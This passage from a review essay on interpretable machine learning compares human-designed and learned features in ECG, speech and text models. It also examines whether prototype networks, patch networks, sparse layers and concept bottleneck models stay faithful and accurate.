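The two ties are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. The test set for diagnosis had only 827 recordings, of which 11 showed atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), so one or two recordings could noticeably change the score for that condition. In the five-year prediction, the human features included the patient's age and other clinical variables, which the network did not get. The random forest may have come close partly because of these extra inputs.

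The researchers also varied the amount of training data. On diagnosis, the human features reached their best score with 100,000 recordings, and the network needed 500,000 to match it. On the five-year prediction, the network needed about seven times as many recordings as the random forest to reach an AUROC of 85. The network kept the settings chosen for the full dataset, which may have hurt its performance on small samples. Good features reduce the number of examples a model needs, as the argument about the bright pixels implies. But on age, the network was ahead at every size tested, so having few examples favours human features only if they contain the information the task requires.

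A later study helps separate the effect of learning features from that of pretraining. In *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models for Multi-Label Structural Heart Disease Screening*, Do, Do and colleagues (2026) used 100,000 ECGs to detect six structural heart problems, such as thickened walls and leaking valves, which doctors normally confirm by ultrasound.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
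| Boosted trees on 166 human-designed features | 80.2 |
| Network trained from scratch on the same ECGs | 82.5 |
| Foundation model, trained further on the same ECGs | 85.1 |

The foundation model scored 4.9 points higher than the human features, but a network with no other training data scored only 2.3 points higher. About half of the lead therefore appeared only with pretraining, though this split is rough because the two networks also differ in design. Anyone who compared only the foundation model with the human features would have attributed the whole lead to learned features.

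In *SignalMC-MED*, Gustafsson, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of model, a weighted sum, to make predictions from each set of features. They fitted it to features of ten-minute recordings from 22,256 emergency visits, without adjusting the networks that computed them. CSFM, a foundation model for heart and pulse signals, did best overall. Its results on the ECG alone compared with those of hand-crafted features as follows, averaged over four sizes of training set.

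| Task | Score | Hand-crafted features | CSFM features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past diagnoses | AUROC | 74.8 | 72.9 |
| Whether the patient went home | AUROC | 71.1 | 70.9 |
| Blood test results | Correlation | 0.319 | 0.350 |
| Age | Correlation | 0.678 | 0.752 |
| Sex | AUROC | 65.2 | 79.1 |

The pattern is broadly the same as in Brazil, though the patients, networks and heads are different. The hand-crafted features did better than CSFM on past diagnoses, equally well on whether the patient went home, somewhat worse on blood tests, and clearly worse on age and sex. A network trained on general time series, such as sensor readings, scored only about 67 on past diagnoses, so the kind of pretraining data mattered a lot. Size seems to have mattered less, because larger versions of the same network didn't reliably do better than smaller ones.

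Gustafsson and colleagues also found that adding the hand-crafted ECG features to a network's features consistently improved the predictions. In the studies by Zvuloni and by Do, adding human-supplied measurements to a network helped little or not at all. The likely reason is that those networks were trained on the task and could learn whatever information the measurements contained, while Gustafsson and colleagues did not train theirs further.

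### Speech

*Interpretable Speech Features vs. DNN Embeddings* (Favaro, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) tests whether Rudin's claim about simple models and meaningful features holds for detecting Parkinson's disease from speech. The disease tends to flatten the voice and lengthen pauses. The study used recordings in American English, German, Italian, Czech and two varieties of Spanish, with about 35 to 176 speakers in each set.

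The roughly 140 human-defined features included average pause length, variation in pitch, number of verbs, and how many events in a picture the speaker mentioned. The learned features came from four pretrained speech networks. The F1 score in the table combines the share of patients detected with the share of positive results that are correct.

| Training data | Human-defined measures | Learned features |
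|---|---|---|
| The same language | 81% | 85% |
| All the languages together | 81% | 88% |
| Other languages only | 71% | 79% |

Favaro and colleagues used different classifiers for the two kinds of features, but this probably doesn't explain the gap. They tried five standard algorithms, including boosted trees, on the human-defined measures, and used a fairly simple statistical classifier on the learned features. However, the scores are averages of the best result in each language, and the learned features gave more results to choose from because the researchers considered every layer of two of the networks. This may have inflated the learned features' scores slightly.

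In the last row, where the measures were applied to a new language, the human-defined ones fell furthest behind learned features. This is surprising because one might expect a long pause to mean much the same in Czech as in Italian, and so expect human-defined measures to carry over well.

Pretraining is the obvious confound. TRILLsson, the most consistent of the four networks, is a compact copy of one with more than 600 million parameters, trained on a very large collection of recordings. The choice of recordings can matter a lot. *Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?* (2025) reports that when patients held a vowel, networks pretrained on AudioSet, a collection of general sounds, did much better than networks pretrained on speech. If the learned features' lead comes from a particular training collection, another network could give quite different results.

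Favaro and colleagues recommend learned features for detecting the disease and human-defined ones for following a patient over time. If a patient's pauses grow from half a second to a whole second, a doctor knows what has got worse, which she couldn't tell from a change in feature 212 of a speech network.

### Is a word a meaningful feature?

The definition of a meaningful feature used here requires only that anyone can check it, so the presence of the word "mortgage" in an email qualifies. Rudin and colleagues instead class text as raw data because they consider a single word no more useful on its own than a pixel. Whether a word helps to predict anything by itself depends on the task.

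Linear models are well suited to sorting articles by topic. Suppose half of all articles are about sport, and "goal" appears in 20% of those and 2% of the rest. Seeing "goal" then multiplies the odds of sport by 10. If "match" multiplies them by 5 and "court" halves them, an article with all three words has odds of 10 × 5 × ½ = 25 to 1, or a 96% chance of being about sport. This treats the words as independent within each topic, which is only roughly true. In log-odds, the calculation is a weighted sum, and one misleading word does little harm because the others outweigh it. This is why linear models on word counts have long worked well for sorting news and filtering spam.

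Opinions are harder because words modify one another. Take four equally common reviews, "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". An additive model gives "not" a single weight, which can't both lower the score of "good" and raise the score of "bad". The model can therefore get at most three of the four right, the same 75% limit as in the ring of pixels. But this is head cost, since a small decision tree that checks for "not" and then for "good" classifies all four correctly using the same words.

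Ignoring word order causes a different kind of loss. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have the same word counts, so any model that uses only those counts, however complicated, must give them the same answer. This loss is feature cost, because the information is missing from the features. It will reduce accuracy on any task that depends on who did what to whom, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", or on whether one sentence follows from another.

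People can fix some of this by hand, for example by adding a feature for the pair "not bad", which is as easy to check as a single word. But a vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million ordered pairs, and pair features still wouldn't capture "not at all bad". A language model learns one representation of negation that works across many phrasings, much as a convolutional network learns to detect a diagonal once for the whole picture.

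Even for classifying text by topic, a good linear model may be too long to read in full, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words gives it 20,000 weights. A person can look up the weights of the 200 words in a particular email, but this explains only that decision, not the whole model. Cutting the model down to 50 words would make it readable, but many emails would contain few or none of those words.

So words seem to be meaningful features that are sufficient for some tasks. Language models should therefore gain little over word counts on topic classification and a great deal on inference. The size of the gain on real text depends on how often word order changes the answer, and we can't determine that from examples like these.

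When the input is sound, a model that uses the words also needs a transcript. In the 2025 work on Parkinson's disease, the best text-only model had an F1 score of 70%, about the same as the 66% for the best vocal features on the same data. The researchers used manual transcripts where they could. When they used only automatic ones, errors in French cut one text model's score to around 60%.

### When human features keep up

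In these studies, using human features instead of learned ones on raw inputs often added no more error than using an interpretable model on tables. On TabArena, the best additive model had about 20% more error than the leading pretrained network. In the Brazilian study, models using human ECG features had roughly 8% more error than the network on future atrial fibrillation, counting error as 100 minus AUROC, and about 68% more on age. In the study by Do and colleagues, human features led to about 33% more error on structural heart disease. The tasks and scores differ too much for an exact comparison, but it seems wrong to say that human features are always much worse on raw inputs.

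The best predictor of the gap is whether people designed the features for the question being asked. Features designed for diagnosing heart rhythm problems do that well, and tumour measurements predict stage well. The comparison slightly favours these features, because doctors partly define the rhythm problems and the stages by those same measurements. Existing features do badly when no human rule defines the answer, as when predicting age or sex from a heart trace.

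Human-designed features might still do well at estimating age. Zvuloni and colleagues gave the random forest features made for other purposes and didn't ask cardiologists to invent new ones for age, so the gap they measured is the accuracy lost by using existing features. Part of that gap might close if researchers worked out what information the network uses and how to measure it. For photographs of everyday objects, people have had decades to design such features and have not come close to matching the accuracy of learned ones.

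Human features' other main advantage used to be that they worked better on small samples, but pretraining has weakened it. Learned features did better on average across the six speech collections, even though the smallest had only about 35 speakers. Human features kept their advantage on small samples in the Brazilian study, where the network had no pretraining.

Some of these results are also hard to count as successes for human features. In the breast cancer study, software found and classified the cells, presumably with a neural network. Favaro and colleagues used a neural speech recogniser to transcribe the recordings and time the words. A pathologist understands what "number of immune cells" means and can check the count on a slide, but she can't follow how the software computed it from the pixels. The small loss of accuracy from using human features in the breast cancer study therefore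 suggests that named quantities contain most of the useful information, but it doesn't show that they can be obtained without a network. A readable formula built on such counts would be a hybrid model.

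## Can people read the features in prototype, patch and sparse-layer models?

The cell counts in the breast cancer study have names because people told the software what to count. Most photograph collections are labeled only with the answer, such as the species of a bird. Prototype networks, patch networks and sparse final layers are meant to be readable without named features. They all have a simple head, so whether people can read them depends on whether the features mean what they appear to mean.

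### How a prototype network scores a bird

The best-known prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. Rudin is one of them, and ProtoPNet is her main evidence that interpretable image models need not lose accuracy. It classifies photographs of 200 bird species in four steps:

1. An ordinary convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds a list of 128 or more numbers describing that part of the picture.
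2. The model compares the cells with its prototypes, which are lists of the same length. It has 10 prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all.
3. For each prototype, it finds the closest cell and converts the distance into a similarity score.
4. The head takes a weighted sum of the scores for each species, and the highest sum wins.

The similarity score is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

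where d is the distance to the closest cell and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head of the bird scored 6.5 against a head prototype and the wing scored 4.4 against a wing prototype. With weights of 1, these two matches add 10.9 to the woodpecker's total.

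Training pulls each photograph towards at least one prototype of its own species and pushes it away from the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can view the prototype as the corresponding part of that photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement can't change a correct prediction made with enough confidence, under certain conditions, mainly that the prototypes move only a short way.

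They built ProtoPNets on six standard networks and compared each with the plain version.

| Base network | Plain network | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

ProtoPNet raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the other four, by up to 3.5 percentage points. The best ProtoPNet was 2.1 points less accurate than the best plain network, so it made about 12% more errors. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but this gives a reader up to 30 prototypes per species to look at, and plain networks can be combined too. These results are for photographs cropped to the bird. On full photographs, single ProtoPNets were right 73% to 76% of the time.

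### What a prototype's picture leaves out

*This looks like what?*, a 2025 survey of such models, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: its head is linear, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, so ProtoPNet passes the test of whether a hybrid's predictions use only its exposed features. The design doesn't guarantee that each feature responds only to what its picture shows. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, pointed out in a footnote that two images can be close in a network's features without sharing anything a person would recognise.

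Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that matched patches can hide what a ProtoPNet relies on. They trained ProtoPNets on photographs of 200 bird species, after heavily compressing the photographs of 100 of those species in JPEG format. Compression leaves faint marks that people barely notice. One model was right 82.1% of the time on test photographs prepared in the same way, but only 46.1% of the time on the originals. When the researchers removed the compression from a photograph, the similarity scores of its top prototypes fell sharply. The network had been using the compression marks to tell species apart, but someone looking at the matched patches would have seen only bird parts. A model trained on hospital scans could have the same problem if most of the cancer scans came from one machine and most of the healthy scans from another.

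In another experiment, they altered test photographs to try to make a prototype match the wrong part of the bird, such as making a head prototype match the stomach. They changed the brightness by at most 8 of 255 levels, too little for a person to see. With ResNet-34 as the base network, this worked for at least one of the top five prototypes in 93% of the photographs tried. This result is less worrying than the JPEG result, because noise designed to fool a network rarely occurs by accident, and ordinary networks have the same weakness.

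Both problems have partial remedies. Compressing a random half of the training photographs, regardless of species, made the scores much steadier and lowered accuracy on the originals by about 2 points. But this works only if somebody already suspects compression. Training on deliberately altered photographs cut the stomach attack's success rate from 93% to 27%, but accuracy fell from 79.6% to 58.8%.

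The box drawn around a matched patch can also be misleading. Each of the 49 cells corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square, but the layers below combine information from a much larger area. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, used a program to lower the prototype's score as much as possible by changing only the pixels outside the box. The score would not have moved if the box showed everything that mattered. They then retrained ProtoPNet in two ways, one that hid random rectangles of the training images and another that added a penalty if the scores changed when everything outside the box was hidden.

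| Training | Fall in prototype score | Accuracy before the change | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Random masking | 5.0% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Masking and penalty | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

This repair didn't reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs, and masking alone improved it. The repair was less effective on ProtoPool, a related model, where the fall shrank only from 11.2% to 8.4%. Even a perfectly placed box doesn't show which aspect of the patch produced the match. For this reason, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) had proposed adding an explanation to each prototype.

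### What people make of the explanations

Kim, Meister and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each for *HIVE* (2021). In the main task, participants saw a bird photograph and four predictions, each with its explanation but without the species name, and had to pick the correct prediction. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The results below are for photographs that the model classified correctly.

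| Model | Explanation | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with GradCAM | Heat map computed after training | 71.2% |
| ProtoPNet | Pairs of matching patches | 54.5% |
| BagNet | Heat map of evidence from patches | 45.6% |
| ProtoTree | Prototypes arranged in a decision tree | 33.8% |

All three models with built-in explanations did worse than an ordinary network with a heat map added afterwards, the sort of explanation Rudin rejects. ProtoPNet's 54.5% may overstate how well people understood the model. Its prototypes come from photographs of the predicted species, so participants could have compared the birds directly and ignored the network's matches.

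People also tended to believe the explanations they saw. When Kim and colleagues showed participants one ProtoPNet prediction at a time, they accepted 73% of the correct predictions and 54% of the wrong ones. Yet participants said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 points more accurate, depending on the stakes. ProtoPNet's accuracy loss of up to 3.5 points is smaller than that, but its explanations gave these people only limited help in spotting mistakes.

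The same study asked participants how similar the matched patches looked and found no significant correlation between their answers and ProtoPNet's scores. But the reported p-values imply only about ten data points, too few to detect anything but a strong correlation. The participants also weren't bird experts, and an ornithologist might learn more from a matched wing bar.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

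Recent work mostly tries to make each prototype stand for one recognisable part. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes scores for consistency and stability, which roughly measure whether a prototype matches the same part in different images and still matches it when an image changes slightly. It also describes a method that illustrates each prototype with several training examples instead of one. If all the examples show red wings against different backgrounds, a reader can rule out the background as what the prototype represents.

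*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users repair prototypes. If a prototype matches wings in some photographs and tails in others, a user can sort the patches into groups, and the program splits the prototype accordingly. In the evaluation, 54 participants, 18 each for birds, cars and pets, judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent than the old ones. They may have been inclined to say yes because they had just sorted the patches themselves.

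The newest tests rely less on users' opinions of their own repairs. In *ProDG* (2026), participants chose which of two explanations better matched an image, one based on the network's most activated classes and the other on random classes. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet, but the test is easy because a rough idea of the object is often enough to reject a random class. *DisParQ* (2026) tested its own method and two competitors with a harder task. Its 120 participants rated how consistently each prototype picked out a part and answered questions about finding parts, without knowing which method had produced the prototype. The sample of people is large, but each type of question covered only 21 prototypes per method, seven for each of three datasets.

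A prototype could do well on all of these measures and still have the JPEG problem. If every wing in the training photographs of a species carries the same compression marks, people will agree that the prototype shows a wing and will find that wing in new photographs, but they won't know how much of the score comes from the marks. To find out, someone has to change the image and measure the score again, as Hoffmann and colleagues did.

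Medical images make it even harder for people to notice such problems. Almost anyone can see that a bird's stomach isn't its head, but fewer people can judge whether two patches of lung look alike for the right reason. That judgment is harder still when a model predicts future disease. Mirai, for example, is a network that predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer in the following years. The review *Deep learning in breast cancer risk prediction* lists an AUROC of 79 for it on a test of 13,356 cases, 244 of them positive. Suppose a prototype version of Mirai matched a patch of apparently healthy tissue to a patch from a woman who developed cancer four years later. A radiologist could see both patches but would have no way to tell whether the resemblance meant anything. She could, however, check a feature such as a difference in density between the two breasts.

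### Evidence from small patches

A BagNet, the patch network in Kim's table, has no trouble with misplaced boxes, because each of its features depends on one small square of the image and nothing else. Brendel and Bethge made it by changing a standard network so that no feature in the last layer could draw on more than a square of 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side. The score for a class c is

score(c) = average over all patches of w(c) · h(patch)

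Here h(patch) is a list of 2,048 features computed from one patch, and w(c) holds the weights for class c. Their product is the patch's evidence for the class. Plotting this evidence for every patch gives a heat map over the image, and the average of the heat map is exactly the class score.

A BagNet is therefore an additive model whose inputs are patches instead of columns. Pixels within a patch can interact freely, so a BagNet could recognise the diagonal pair of bright pixels in the ring puzzle. Because patches can't interact with one another, Brendel and Bethge note that five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

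The model still did surprisingly well on ImageNet. The scores below count a prediction as correct if the right category is among the model's top five out of 1,000.

| Model | Area that each feature covers | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier models with local features | Small patches | Up to 75% |
| BagNet | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.5% |
| BagNet | 33 × 33 pixels | 87.6% |
| VGG-16 | Whole image | 90.1% |

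A patch of 33 by 33 pixels covers about 2% of the image. Accuracy is only 2.5 points lower than VGG-16's, though that means about 25% more errors. The gap is probably this small because VGG-16 also relies mostly on local detail. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled the images in a way that kept textures but destroyed shapes, VGG-16 still classified 79.4% of them correctly. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image, so restricting a network to patches may lose more accuracy today than it did in 2019.

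People can see which patches of an image a BagNet uses as evidence and how much each one contributes. This can reveal mistakes that accuracy figures don't show, and roughly what caused them. The model often recognised a tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It also took the green edges of sliced cucumber as evidence for a Granny Smith apple.

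But a heat map doesn't explain why a patch counts as evidence. It shows only the amount of "evidence for tench", which is like the feature "malignant" on a smaller scale. Brendel and Bethge call the model interpretable only in how it combines evidence from patches.

People also had trouble seeing how the evidence leads to the prediction, which is the step that is supposed to be transparent. Kim and colleagues showed participants a BagNet's heat maps for four bird species and asked which species the model had predicted. The model always predicts the species whose map has the most total evidence, but participants identified it only 50% of the time even when the model was right, because the maps for the leading species look much alike. Printing the four totals would make the prediction clear, but people would learn nothing new about the birds.

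### Fewer features in the last layer

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use their sparse final layer, with its 20 or so features per category, to predict the model's output. Online workers saw five of the features that a model used for an unnamed category, along with their weights and pictures illustrating them. They then picked which of three photographs the model would rate most likely to belong to that category. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original layer, which is close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Part of this gap arises because five features are a quarter of the sparse layer's 20 but a tiny share of the original layer's 2,048.

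The result may also have depended on using a less accurate network. Wong and colleagues mostly illustrate image features with networks trained to resist small alterations to images, because pictures of an ordinary network's features are often hard to interpret. This training lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74.0% to 61.2%, and the sparse layer lowered it further to 60.0%. If the workers saw features from these networks, as seems likely, then making the model this understandable lowered its accuracy by 14 points, nearly all of it through the training that made the features recognisable. ProtoPNet similarly lost accuracy when Hoffmann and colleagues trained it to resist the stomach attack.

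Sparse layers have also helped to find faults in language models. One model for detecting toxic comments had been given extra training to stop it treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of abuse. Wong and colleagues found from its sparse layer that it now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. They checked this by adding "christianity" to abusive sentences. In their examples, the toxicity score fell by only 0.03 to 0.06, but that was enough to change the classification. Such a test supports an interpretation better than word clouds alone, because it tests what the feature does.

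Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, went further and used an average of five features per class from a shared pool of 50. Their method first trains a network with a penalty that encourages its features to respond to different places in the image. It then selects the 50 features, fits the sparse layer, and retrains the rest of the network to suit that layer. They report that the resulting model keeps 97% to 100% of the original accuracy on four datasets. The relative difference looks larger when measured in errors instead of accuracy.

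| Dataset | Original, 2,048 features | 5 of 50 features per class | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 86.6% | 84.0% | +19% |
| Birds (NABirds) | 84.2% | 81.7% | +16% |
| Cars | 93.2% | 92.0% | +18% |
| Aircraft | 90.0% | 90.1% | −1% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 72.8% | +14% |

Even the tie on aircraft is partly due to the penalty, which raised the full model's accuracy to 91.4% when the researchers applied it to that model too.

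Nearly all of the accuracy loss comes from limiting the model to 50 features in total. When each class could draw its five features from all 2,048, accuracy was 86.5% on CUB and 76.7% on ImageNet, about the same as the original model's or slightly better. So limiting each class to five features barely reduces accuracy if the network can adapt its features to that limit. Wong's method, which leaves the network unchanged, reached only 58.0% on ImageNet with at most five features per class. Most of the improvement presumably comes from retraining, which makes each feature contribute more to the classification.

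Norrenbrock and colleagues write that they could match several of the learned features to attributes that people use, based on CUB's labels, which record details such as whether a bird has a red wing. The sharing of features across species gives some reason to expect them to correspond to visible traits. With 200 species, five features per species and a pool of 50 features, the average feature is used for 20 species, so it can't simply detect one of them.

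But a few matches don't show that all 50 features are meaningful, and even a good match is weak evidence of meaning. Birds of one species tend to share many traits, so a feature that responds to 20 species will correlate with any trait those species share, even if it doesn't respond to that trait. With more than a hundred attributes to try, a few good matches could also occur by chance. The penalty for overlap makes features respond to different places, but not necessarily to different traits. A better test would be to edit a photograph so that the red wing becomes brown and see whether the "red wing" feature falls while the others stay the same.

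## Does the accuracy of concept bottleneck models come from their concepts?

Norrenbrock and colleagues had to work out after training which of their 50 features, if any, stood for a red wing. The designers of a *concept bottleneck model* choose what each feature should stand for before training. The network learns to score concepts such as "red wing" and "curved beak" to match people's labels, and the head predicts the species from these scores. If this works as intended, a birdwatcher can check each score against the photograph.

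Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, and later accounts of their accuracy differ. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write that the early ones were significantly less accurate than black boxes. But Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured no loss on CUB, the bird photographs researchers usually use to test such models. An ordinary network identified the right species 77.4% of the time, and a concept bottleneck model 77.6%. This is suspiciously good, because the concepts came from only 12 of 27 groups of attributes, picked at random, and leaving out more than half of the groups should make birds harder to identify.

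### Three ways to train the model

The model has two parts:

concept scores = g(x), prediction = f(g(x))

Here x is the photograph, g is a deep network that gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, and f is the head, often a weighted sum. Training uses two measures of error. The concept loss L_c compares the scores with the concept labels c, and the task loss L_y compares the predicted species with the true species y. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

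- *Independent training* fits g to minimise L_c(g(x), c). Separately, it fits f to minimise L_y(f(c), y), using the true labels instead of the network's scores.
- *Sequential training* fits g in the same way and freezes it, then fits f to minimise L_y(f(g(x)), y).
- *Joint training* fits both parts at once to minimise L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_c(g(x), c), where λ sets how much the concepts count.

In independent training, the head isn't trained on the network's scores, so it can't learn to use their quirks. In sequential training it is, so it can learn to use any quirks the scores already have. In joint training, the error on the species also changes g, which can add information to the scores that helps the head.

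A person can correct a concept's score, just as they could correct the diameter of a skin spot. If the beak is plainly curved, they can set "curved beak" to 1. On CUB, experimenters usually correct a group of related concepts at once, such as all the wing colours. In some versions, the head receives the score before the network converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A certain "yes" would be infinite on that scale, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores to mean "yes" and the 5th percentile to mean "no".

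### How a score can identify a species

Suppose that two equally common species both have curved beaks, and that "beak is curved" is the only concept. A head given only a yes or no for this concept would be right half the time. Now suppose the network scores every photograph of species A 0.62 and every photograph of species B 0.71. Both scores round to "yes", so the network's concept accuracy is 100%. But a head given the scores themselves can predict A below 0.665 and B above it, and it will always be right.

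A birdwatcher who saw 0.71 would probably take it for the model's confidence that the beak is curved, when it is a code for species B. If she corrected 0.62 to 1 because the beak is certainly curved, the head would switch from the correct species to B.

This is *leakage*, which means that information about the answer reaches the head through the concept scores without being part of what the concepts mean. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the usual formal definition:

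I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Ĉ is the network's score for a concept, C is the true label, Y is the answer, and I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the true label carries 0 bits of information about the species and the score carries 1 bit. A score can also leak information about other concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. Here that is 100% minus 50%, or 50 percentage points.

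Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage comes from how people train these models. The concept loss trains each score to contain its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information too. The usual concept loss is −log(score) when the concept is present, which is 0.02 for a score of 0.98 and 0.01 for a score of 0.99. So if species A and B both have the concept, the network could distinguish them by scoring A 0.98 and B 0.99, with almost no increase in the loss.

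Almudévar and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from MPI3D, a set of pictures that vary in known ways. The task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts were other properties of the picture that reveal little about shape. The concept bottleneck model got every concept right and also named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time. The researchers then added a penalty that pulls each concept's score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent, so that the score can't carry other information. At the strictest setting, the model still recognised the concepts, but its accuracy on shape fell to 24.9%. So on this task, the model needed leaked information to name the shape correctly in about three quarters of the pictures.

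On CUB, the strictest penalty lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.5%. The usual concept labels for CUB allow a kind of leakage that this penalty cannot detect, so the small drop does not show that little information leaks there.

### When the labels give away the species

For each of CUB's 11,788 photographs, one online worker recorded the bird's attributes. Koh and colleagues reduced the 312 attributes to 112 concepts and, to remove mistakes, used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same labels. As a result, a bird can be labelled "yellow wing" even when its wing is out of view, and if most photographs of a species show brown males, the grey females are labelled brown too.

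Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species-wide labels agree with the workers' labels for about 82% of the pairs of photograph and concept. Counting only the labels that workers were certain about raises this to just 84%. Yet the models they trained on species-wide labels matched those labels about 95% of the time. To match them that often, a model would have to predict what birds of each species usually look like, not just what each photograph shows.

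The species-wide labels make this easy, because each species has its own pattern of 112 yeses and noes. A network can recognise the bird by any means, such as the shape of its head, and then output the pattern for that species as its concept scores. The classification head only has to match the pattern to the species. Every score can be exactly 0 or 1, so neither rounding the scores nor penalising their decimals would prevent this. That probably explains why the strictest penalty reduced accuracy so little on CUB.

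### How far the recorded concepts go

To find out how much the concepts contribute, Saralajew and colleagues predicted the species using only the workers' labels for each photograph. They tried a weighted sum, a small neural network and boosted trees. None was right more than 37.5% of the time.

We can use these results to split the accuracy lost to interpretability into measured parts. The first two rows below come from the audit, with labels left blank where workers marked them as not observable. The last row is for the ordinary network of Almudévar and colleagues.

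| Model | Input | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Recorded concepts | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| Small neural network | Recorded concepts | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary image network | Photograph | 77.4% | 22.6% |

The total cost is about 45 points, of which 5 are head cost and 40 are feature cost. Boosted trees reached 36.0%, so they don't change the split. Comparing against the stronger image network in *Take 5*, which was 86.6% accurate, would raise the feature cost to 49 points. The true head cost is probably somewhat larger than 5 points, because a weighted sum of 112 concepts for 200 species has 22,400 weights, more than anyone would read. But feature cost is plainly the larger part, which fits the view that the accuracy cost comes from unlearned features.

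However, careless recording accounts for part of the 40 points. An ornithologist who filled in the same 112 boxes would make fewer mistakes than an online worker, so her labels would allow higher accuracy.

A concept bottleneck model seems to avoid the loss of accuracy entirely. In the audit, the bottleneck model reached 72.6% and a *concept embedding model*, a more flexible relative, reached 76.9%. Comparing these figures with 37.5% isn't quite fair, because both models learned from the species-wide labels. When the researchers trained them on the workers' labels for each photograph, the models reached 58.2% and 67.5%, still 21 and 30 points more than the labels themselves support.

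Some of that surplus may not be leakage. Saralajew and colleagues call 37.5% the centre of a "reference band" rather than a ceiling, because a network can detect how curved a beak is, while the label records only yes or no. Training can also average out labelling mistakes. If workers mislabel one beak in five at random, a network trained on thousands of their labels can become more reliable than any one worker. The audit therefore had to examine the inside of the models to find the source of the extra accuracy.

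### Two lists of numbers for every concept

Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, were an attempt to keep named concepts without losing accuracy. For each concept, the network computes a score c and two lists of numbers from the photograph, a for when the concept is present and b for when it is absent. The head receives

c × a + (1 − c) × b

The head receives list a if the score is 1 and list b if it is 0. In the audit, each list had 16 numbers, so the head received 16 × 112 = 1,792 numbers, although a person inspecting the model would see only the 112 scores. Two photographs can have identical scores but different lists, so the model does not meet the requirement that a hybrid predict using only its exposed features.

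Correcting a score from 1 to 0 replaces list a with list b. But the network also computed b from the photograph, so b can contain much of the same unnamed information.

Almudévar and colleagues measured how much information the head's input contains about attributes that were not among the concepts, beyond what the concepts already imply. On MPI3D, the input removed 43% of the uncertainty about these attributes in the embedding model, compared with 28% in the bottleneck model and 35% in an ordinary network. The embedding model again leaked the most on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. But the two kinds of concept model were about equal on a dataset of simple coloured shapes, and there was no clear difference on CUB.

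On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues took trained models and tried to predict the species from only a weighted sum of the concept scores, then from only the scores rounded to yes or no, and finally from the embedding model's hidden lists.

| What predicts the species | Bottleneck, species-wide labels | Embedding, species-wide labels | Bottleneck, per-image labels | Embedding, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
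| The model itself | 72.6% | 76.9% | 58.2% | 67.5% |
| Concept scores | 69.0% | 69.7% | 57.2% | 52.2% |
| Rounded scores | 68.5% | 69.5% | 52.1% | 38.8% |
| Hidden lists | – | 75.0% | – | 68.6% |

The last column shows the leakage most clearly. Rounded scores predict the species 38.8% of the time, about as well as the workers' labels do. Keeping the decimals adds 13 points, and the hidden lists add another 15. Some of the 13 points may be legitimate, because 0.71 can also mean that a beak is only slightly curved. The 15 points from the hidden lists are leakage, because a person who reads the scores never sees the lists.

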